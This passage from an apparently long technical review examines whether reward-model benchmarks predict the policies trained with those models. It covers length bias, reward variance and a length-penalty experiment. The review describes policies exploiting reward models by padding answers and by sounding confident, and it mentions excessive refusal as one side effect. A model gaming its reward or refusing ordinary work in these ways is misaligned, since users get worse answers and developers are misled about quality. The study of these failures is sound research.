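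That is a strong result, but it depends on the choice of generator. When the researchers tried stronger models, too many of the 16 responses were correct, which left little for the reward models to distinguish. The 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak policy whose answers vary a lot in quality.

### The same reward models after PPO

Malik and colleagues then used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, and averaged each policy's scores over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1.

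| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3 8B | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tülu 3 8B, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu 3 8B, trained only on Skywork's preference pairs | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

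The reward models in the last row scored highest on the benchmark and did best in best-of-N selection, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. The nine in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other.

In the published figures, RewardBench 2 scores correlate with PPO results at 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the three models that the researchers deliberately corrupted with flipped labels, the correlation is −0.72, though the correlation with best-of-N results is still 0.65. RM-Bench's average score and PPE's correctness score also correlate with PPO results at about −0.72, so the negative correlation isn't limited to RewardBench 2.

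The negative figure comes mostly from the five reward models whose base model or training prompts did not match the policy's, so it does not mean that better reward models train worse policies. Among the nine that did match, the benchmark predicts almost nothing about the resulting policy. It can still identify a very bad reward model.

Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to lineage and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They do not establish why lineage matters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding from two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one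 built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. However, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model, so the difference in the PPO results must arise in later training.

The PPO figures can also miss overfitting to style, because each comes from the best checkpoint across runs with various settings. If a policy improved for a while and then began to pad its answers, the best checkpoint would come from before the padding, and the reward model responsible would look harmless.

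### A top score and a weak policy

An earlier experiment gave similar reason for caution about the original RewardBench. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of two sizes on either UltraFeedback, which contains machine-made preferences, or a larger mixture that included it. They used each reward model for best-of-16 selection and for PPO on Tülu 2 13B, which scored 56.8 before training.

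| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | After PPO | After PPO, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The 13B mixture model came first on RewardBench by almost six points but led to the weakest policy. The PPO results span only 1.2 points, so the ranking from one run could be luck. But the four policies rank in the same order in the last column, which comes from training on a different set of prompts. The chance of that match occurring at random is 1 in 24.

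The same project produced the Tülu 2.5 reward models that RM-Bench later tested. One of them, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, scored answers almost entirely on style. PPO with that reward model still raised the policy's average from 49.8 to 51.3 over the five categories other than safety. The policy also outperformed those trained on Stack Exchange and on helpful and harmless dialogues, whose reward models had higher Hard scores. The Chatbot Arena policy's safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4, which may reflect the voters' preference for unsafe answers more than their preference for formatting.

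Some of that average comes from AlpacaEval, whose judge may reward style. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept raising AlpacaEval results while GSM8K accuracy fell.

### Ten reward models with known amounts of noise

The reward models in these experiments differ in several ways at once. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes a more controlled design, in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true, or golden, reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs.

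For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it optimised the proxy:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{golden}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average golden reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Of the other two policies, one optimises the proxy and the other optimises the golden reward, with identical settings. If the average golden reward is 1 at the start, 3 after training on the golden reward and 2 after training on the proxy, the normalised drop ratio (NDR) is 0.5.

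The proxy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated with this ratio, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak, which seems to understate correlations of this size, although policies did vary considerably even when their reward models were about equally accurate.

The subject of the test prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with best-of-N results at 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for chat, but with PPO results at only 0.15 and 0.19. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO. A length test based on school mathematics may therefore be fairly useful for predicting how well a reward model selects mathematics answers, but may predict little about the results of reinforcement learning.

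Random label noise is probably a favourable case for accuracy as a predictor. The paper works out what would happen if the proxy were the golden reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let $\sigma_r^2$ be the variance of the golden reward and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. On average, each extra point of proxy reward then brings $d$ points of golden reward, and accuracy $A$ depends only on $d$:

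$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

An accuracy of 75% means $d = 0.5$, so half of any gain in the proxy is real. At 60% accuracy, only about a tenth is real. Under these assumptions, a developer can calculate the real share of a gain from accuracy alone.

Length bias violates the assumption that noise is independent. Scattered errors give a policy no common pattern to learn, but a bonus for length applies to every prompt, so a policy can collect it by writing more. Two reward models can be equally accurate on a benchmark when only one has a flaw that training can exploit systematically. Even with random flips, the researchers found that among combinations of similar accuracy, the golden reward held steady under heavy selection in some and declined in others.

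### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this spread can matter more than the ranking. They measure it with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt.

1. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. In the simplest case, where each response $y$ has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ and there is no KL penalty, the slope of the expected reward is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average score.
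2. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, every slope is close to zero and the policy hardly moves.
3. It also can't speed up quickly, because the slopes themselves change slowly when the variance is low. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.
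4. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still have a variance as small as one likes.
5. The variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

In an invented example, a policy gives each of three responses, one good, one fair and one bad, a probability of one third. Reward model P ranks all three correctly but scores them almost equally. Reward model Q ranks the bad response above the fair one.

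| Response | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

After one training step of size 1, the probability of the good response is 33.6% with P and 40.3% with Q. Average true quality rises from 0.500 to 0.502 with P and to 0.547 with Q, a gain about 20 times as large. P is better for best-of-N selection because it never picks a worse response over a better one, whereas Q picks the bad response whenever the sample contains fair and bad responses but no good one.

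Multiplying P's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But real training estimates the slopes from a limited sample of responses, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the sampling noise. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments.

The main experiment used ArmoRM as the true reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. The researchers trained five reward models on different blends of the policy's own responses and responses from other models, and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from six reward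 models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation with accuracy is partly a result of the design.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score. However, it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

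A length bonus spreads out the scores of long and short answers, so it can raise reward variance and make the policy learn faster to write longer answers. Removing the bonus will often bring the scores closer together. A developer who compares the two versions after a fixed number of training steps might then see less improvement with the corrected reward model and conclude that the correction made it worse, when the policy has only learned more slowly.

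The two studies seem to disagree about whose responses to test on. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own were poor at training the policy, which tended to exploit their errors. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. The difference probably comes from how they made their reward models. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which lowers accuracy on all kinds of text, whereas Razin and colleagues trained on different responses, which makes a reward model accurate on some kinds of text and inaccurate on others. Style bias is more like the second case, since the way a reward model scores length can change with the set of responses.

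### Benchmark rank and bias

A high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a reward model has little bias, so developers may need to test for bias separately. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined this for social bias in 24 models. RewardBench scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on questions of safety, morality and ethics, but −0.09 with the size of a model's gender bias.

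The gender test resembles a controlled style rewrite because it changes only the pronoun in a sentence and compares the scores. However, it measures a preference for one pronoun rather than for length. With 24 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.48 to 0.33, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. The result shows only that a high rank doesn't guarantee that every kind of bias is small.

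Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that two measures of gender bias can disagree. ArmoRM had almost no preference between male and female pronouns, yet it favoured stereotyped sentences about gender more strongly than the other four models they studied in detail. Across 16 dedicated reward models, the two measures correlated at only 0.38. Tests of length bias may disagree in the same way, as the GSM8K rewrites and the correlations on RewardBench 2 did. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any policies, so their work can't show which measure of gender bias matters more in use.

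Other recent benchmarks have had mixed success. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicts results better than two earlier tests of how well reward models handle individual tastes, but its Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy predicted training results poorly, but a score that also assessed the models' reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. This makes sense if some correct verdicts rest on irrelevant features such as length. The method can't be used on ordinary reward models, which produce only a number.

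### What this means for style tests

For best-of-N selection, offline tests are worth trusting if they cover the same subject and use candidates like those the policy will produce. *RM-Bench* reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better best-of-N results in code and mathematics. A developer can also check directly, without training anything, by sampling responses from the actual policy, letting the reward model choose among them, and recording the length and correctness of the chosen answers.

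In reinforcement learning, a very low offline score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but small differences between decent ones are weak evidence of how well the policies they train will perform. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs compared high-quality responses with middling ones, because PPO pushes the policy towards the top of the quality range. This suggests that tests for style bias should compare a good answer with a padded version of itself or a slightly flawed longer answer, as well as with plainly wrong ones. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict training better than its average results. If so, accuracy on pairs where the right answer is shorter deserves more weight than overall accuracy, provided the developer also checks for a bias towards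 short answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful bias correction from a harmful one. A short training run can provide further evidence. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of several sizes by using them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. With the 7B reward model, reward scores rose because answers got longer. With the 72B one, length stayed much more stable and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. The paper found that RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but that a higher score did not always mean a better policy.

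All of this evidence comes from a small number of trained policies: 17 in the RewardBench 2 study, ten in Wen and colleagues' PPO experiment, nine in PPE's validation with DPO, and four for RM-Bench. None of these studies compared reward models selected to differ in length bias but match in other respects. The closest attempt is still the 2023 work by Singhal and colleagues, which found opposite results on two datasets.

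## A length penalty that passed its test and made the model less accurate

Reward models that differ in length bias usually differ in other ways too, so comparing the policies they train can't isolate the effect of length. In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues published an experiment that kept the reward model fixed and varied only the reward deducted for each token the policy wrote. The penalty shortened answers as intended and left accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test unchanged, but the policy became much worse at answering factual questions without options to choose from.

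### The training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model built on Llama, which had the smallest verbosity penalty of the newer models in the GSM8K test. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per response. The policy's reward was

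$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. With $\lambda = 8$, an extra 50 tokens cost 4 points. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8 and trained four policies at each setting, using different random seeds.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that requires only a letter as the answer. They also used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. For each question, the policy wrote its own answer and gave the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answer against the known one. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they questioned the policy's answers and counted how many right ones it changed to wrong ones.

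| Average, with 95% interval | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
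| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At the strongest penalty, the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident, and its stated confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

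The penalty caused this decline, not reinforcement learning by itself. The runs without a penalty used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and their accuracy, confidence and AUC all stayed within about a point of their starting values.

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the loss of accuracy elsewhere. With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, and MMLU accuracy was a point higher. The sycophancy test would not have revealed the problem either.

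### How much the runs establish

The direction of the TriviaQA result is more certain than its size. The interval at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, and an interval estimated by resampling only four runs is often too narrow. Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points. The fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4.

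The harm is clear only where the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. At $\lambda = 4$ the average answer was 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and the four-point loss on TriviaQA was within the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues think they had too few seeds to detect a real effect. That may be right, but the result is also consistent with a moderate penalty doing no harm.

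The Skywork model's scores were only weakly correlated with length in the re-test of length calibration, so it probably had little preference for length to remove. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens probably overcorrected and gave the policy a strong incentive to be brief. The experiment is good evidence that a heavy length penalty can be harmful, but weaker evidence about a correction that removes exactly the bias a reward model has.

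It also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. No one appears to have repeated it yet. The closest comparison is a blog post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, which describes GRPO runs on mathematics with Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. Those runs penalised the length of the models' written reasoning and led to some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing the researchers found very concerning. The tasks and the penalised text were different, so the results don't contradict each other.

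### Why brevity might produce overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, because phrases such as "I am not certain, but" use up tokens. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models used in PPO often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Fein and colleagues found the same fault in the Skywork model used here, which usually scored direct wrong answers above hedged correct ones on GSM8K. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more might therefore learn to gain it by sounding sure. The researchers call this reward bias substitution.

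The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They say that regressing reward on stated confidence, with length held fixed, should confirm it. The explanation also doesn't account for the factual errors, because deleting "I am not certain, but" from a correct answer leaves it correct.

Some of the lost accuracy could come from responses that contained no usable answer. The researchers did not measure whether the penalty led to more refusals. They think this unlikely, partly because the judge compared responses with known answers, but a refusal would fail that comparison just as a wrong answer would.

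The published calibration figures give a small reason to check. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. On the same set of answers, it can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. At $\lambda = 8$, the overall gap is 0.43 but the reported error is 0.41, and rounding can't explain the difference. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of answers, which would happen if some responses stated no readable probability.

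Another result suggests the side effect can take a different form. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues added a similar penalty to PPO for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal, which is closer to overcaution than overconfidence. That evidence consists of examples, not a measured comparison with an unpenalised policy.

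### How a correction passes its own test

The researchers developed a theory of why such damage can escape notice. It begins with a measure they call linear reliance. Let $\phi_1$ be a response's length, $\phi_2$ its confidence, and so on, and collect these features in a vector $\Phi$. The linear reliance of a reward $\tilde R$ on the features is the set of coefficients from a least-squares regression over the audit distribution, the fixed prompts and responses used for testing:

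$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\tilde R]$$

Each coefficient estimates how much the reward changes with one feature when the other listed features stay the same. The standard correction subtracts the length term:

$$\tilde R' = \tilde R - g_1\phi_1$$

Measuring reliance on length again, on the same responses, must now give zero. Least-squares coefficients add and subtract just as the quantities being fitted do, and a regression of length on all the features gives a coefficient of 1 for length and 0 for everything else. The new coefficients are therefore

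$$(g_1, g_2, \dots) - g_1(1, 0, \dots) = (0, g_2, \dots)$$

Suppose a reward has a coefficient of 0.3 on length and 0.2 on confidence. Subtracting the length term changes the length coefficient to 0 and leaves the confidence coefficient at 0.2, whether the correction helps or harms the policy. A length coefficient of zero therefore confirms only that the developer did the subtraction correctly. The GRPO runs used a hand-chosen length penalty, so their length coefficient may not have been zero.

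A reward model's scores can correlate with length even if the model does not rely on it. For example, if longer answers in the audit set sound less confident, and the model gives confident-sounding answers higher scores, its scores will correlate negatively with length.

Subtracting the length term also changes the spread of the scores, and can increase it. In one of the paper's examples, the average squared reward rises from 1.25 to 2.00 because the length term had been partly cancelling the other terms. A change of scale affects training, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty. Pairwise accuracy can't detect such a change because the ranking of responses stays the same.

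### Five classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies that result from the original and corrected rewards. They ask whether true quality rose, fell or stayed the same, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. They group the six possible combinations into five classes by treating neutral and harmful substitution as one.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
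|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection here means any loss of quality without a change in another spurious feature, even if the length bias hasn't reversed. One cause is a penalty that is too large. Another is that length carried real information about quality, so removing its effect also removed some credit for better answers.

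The researchers classify the $\lambda = 8$ runs as harmful substitution because confidence rose by four points and accuracy fell. This label depends on that rise and on treating confidence as spurious. But without the penalty, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.72, so it carried information about correctness. If it also does so among otherwise similar answers to the same question, it is not spurious by the researchers' definition, and the outcome would count as overcorrection, though the loss of accuracy would be just as bad.

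The theory is about quality on the training prompts, which came from UltraFeedback, while the researchers measured accuracy and confidence on TriviaQA. The decline on TriviaQA is worrying because it shows damage outside the training prompts, but it doesn't show whether answers to the training prompts got better or worse.

The outcome can also depend on which audit responses the developer used to estimate the correction. Suppose reward falls with length among short answers and rises with length among long ones. A regression on short answers then gives a negative coefficient and one on longer answers a positive coefficient, so the two corrections adjust rewards in opposite directions. In the paper's simulation, changing only the average length in the audit set changed the coefficient from −1.4 to 1.0 and the outcome from success with side effects to harmful substitution.

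### Why fixed responses cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed responses, however large, can always distinguish a successful correction from a failed one, even if it includes perfect labels of true quality. They construct four cases with the same audit data, reward model and correction but different starting policies. Every audit score is identical across the four cases, yet the correction succeeds in the first, succeeds with side effects in the second, causes harmful substitution in the third and overcorrects in the fourth.

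The argument has four steps.

1. An audit score depends only on the test responses, their features, their true quality, and the rewards before and after correction. Choosing another starting policy changes none of these.
2. The trained policy does depend on the starting policy, because the best policy under the KL penalty reweights the starting policy's responses by $e^{r/\beta}$. Features that occur together in those responses therefore tend to rise or fall together.
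3. Suppose the starting policy's features have a normal distribution with averages of zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $c$. The trained policy's averages are then $\Sigma c/\beta$. A feature can rise because the reward favours it directly or because it correlates with something else the reward favours.
4. Different correlations in the starting policy can therefore produce different outcomes from the same correction.

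A simplified version has two spurious features, length and confidence, alongside true quality. The reward model adds all three with equal weight. They are uncorrelated on the audit responses, so the correction subtracts length exactly and leaves confidence plus quality. Let $\beta = 1$ and let every feature have a standard deviation of 1. In the starting policy, length's correlations with confidence and with quality can each be 0, 0.5 or −0.5, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other.

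| In the starting policy, longer answers are | Confidence after training, original and corrected reward | Quality after training, original and corrected reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Success |
| Worse, less confident | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Success with side effects |
| Better, less confident | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| Better, equally confident | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Overcorrection |

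In the third row, training on the original reward raises quality to 1.5. One point comes from rewarding quality directly and half a point from rewarding length, because this policy's longer answers are also better. The correction removes that half-point. It also raises confidence, because the policy no longer gets a reward for long, hedged answers.

The correction reduces average length by exactly 1 in all four cases, so measuring the trained policy's length would not show which outcome had occurred. Similarly, the shorter answers in the GRPO runs did not show that accuracy had fallen.

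The published proof uses a positive correlation between the two spurious features, so the second feature falls after the correction. This fall still counts as substitution because the definition includes a change in either direction. That is an odd use of the word, since the policy then relies less on both features. Reversing the sign of the correlation, as in the table, makes the second feature rise, and the theorem still holds.

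### What the theorem leaves open

Tests on fixed responses can still find a bias, despite the theorem. If a reward model scores a padded correct answer below a wrong one, the GSM8K test can show that, whatever policy a developer later trains. But the test can't guarantee that removing the bias will improve the policy.

The theorem also doesn't show how often audit scores are misleading in practice. It proves that four such starting policies can exist, but real ones may be less varied. Audit scores can still be useful evidence, as their correlation with best-of-N results suggests.

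The proof also requires audit responses that differ from what the starting policy writes. If the developer samples the audit responses from that policy and knows $\beta$, they can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often writes responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because a few samples then have nearly all the weight.

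The formula describes a fully optimised policy, and the GRPO runs probably didn't get close to one. With $\lambda = 8$ and $\beta = 0.02$, each extra token that doesn't raise the reward model's score would divide a response's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, which would probably have changed the policy much more than training did. The theory gives a reason to expect substitution, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect after 600 steps.

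### The price of certainty

A second theorem shows that the average true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature, for policies trained with and without the correction, are enough to identify the outcome with a simple rule. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes.

The required information is hard to get. Someone has to decide in advance which features are spurious, and a feature missing from the list can change unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result means only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. Someone must also measure true quality, which is straightforward for trivia questions but is the original problem for open-ended writing. The choice of measure can change the result. With MMLU as the measure of quality, the strongest penalty would have counted as neutral substitution at worst.

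Averages can also hide changes. For example, average confidence may stay the same if the policy becomes more confident on half its answers and less confident on the others.

Because measurements have sampling error, the researchers count a feature as unchanged if its average moves by less than the margin of error. This makes it easier to report no side effects from a small, imprecise study. In the GRPO runs, the share of right answers that the policy changed to wrong ones was 58% without a penalty and 60% with the strongest penalty. Given the intervals, the true increase could be about ten points.

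There is some reason to watch for sycophancy, because a length penalty might favour it. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that a language-model judge classed as endorsing the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. But when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the writer, sycophantic verdicts had no reliable association with length.

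The abstract by Lamparth and colleagues in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes a stronger claim, that the association reverses when human and language-model judges disagree. The later version of the paper omits this claim and notes that neither of its two sycophancy measures is a human judgement.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none provided enough evidence to certify success by this standard.

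Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Two of these losses appeared when the researchers re-tested length calibration and the activation probe themselves. Another came from Bu and colleagues, who balanced the training data by length and then ran PPO. The resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before PPO.

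The fourth was Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO. On a summarisation task, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45% at one setting of $\beta$. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. The fifth was Singhal and colleagues' data balancing, which had helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

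Twelve more works reported better policies but did not measure enough other features. A few tracked length or refusals, but none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence. The remaining thirteen did not isolate how the correction affected the quality of a policy's answers.

The survey shows a gap in the evidence, but a correction that was not certified may still have worked. The standard is demanding, and most of the works predate it. For the twelve works with better policies, the available evidence favours the corrections, though the chosen measure of quality could have missed a loss, as MMLU missed the loss on TriviaQA.

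### The recommended checks

The paper's recommendations for anyone proposing a correction come down to seven checks.

1. Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, and compare the results with those from the original reward model.
2. Measure style features that the correction does not target. The minimum set is length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies of different lineages.
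4. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, because a change of scale affects training even when the ranking stays the same.
5. Estimate the correction from differences within each prompt, not from pooled scores.
6. Estimate it separately from human and AI preference data, and see whether the outcome changes.
7. If quality falls, try subtracting only a fraction of the length term. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably carrying useful information.

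The researchers also advise against judging quality with a model that uses the same criteria as the reward model, since both may give high scores to responses with the same faults.

The first two checks matter most, and a single short run can cover both. Best-of-N selection takes less compute but may miss the kind of harm seen in the GRPO runs, because it only chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes. The seventh check is worth applying to the GRPO experiment too. Halving the penalty reduced the drop in TriviaQA accuracy from 15 points to 4, but the researchers tested no smaller nonzero penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have shortened answers without making them less accurate.
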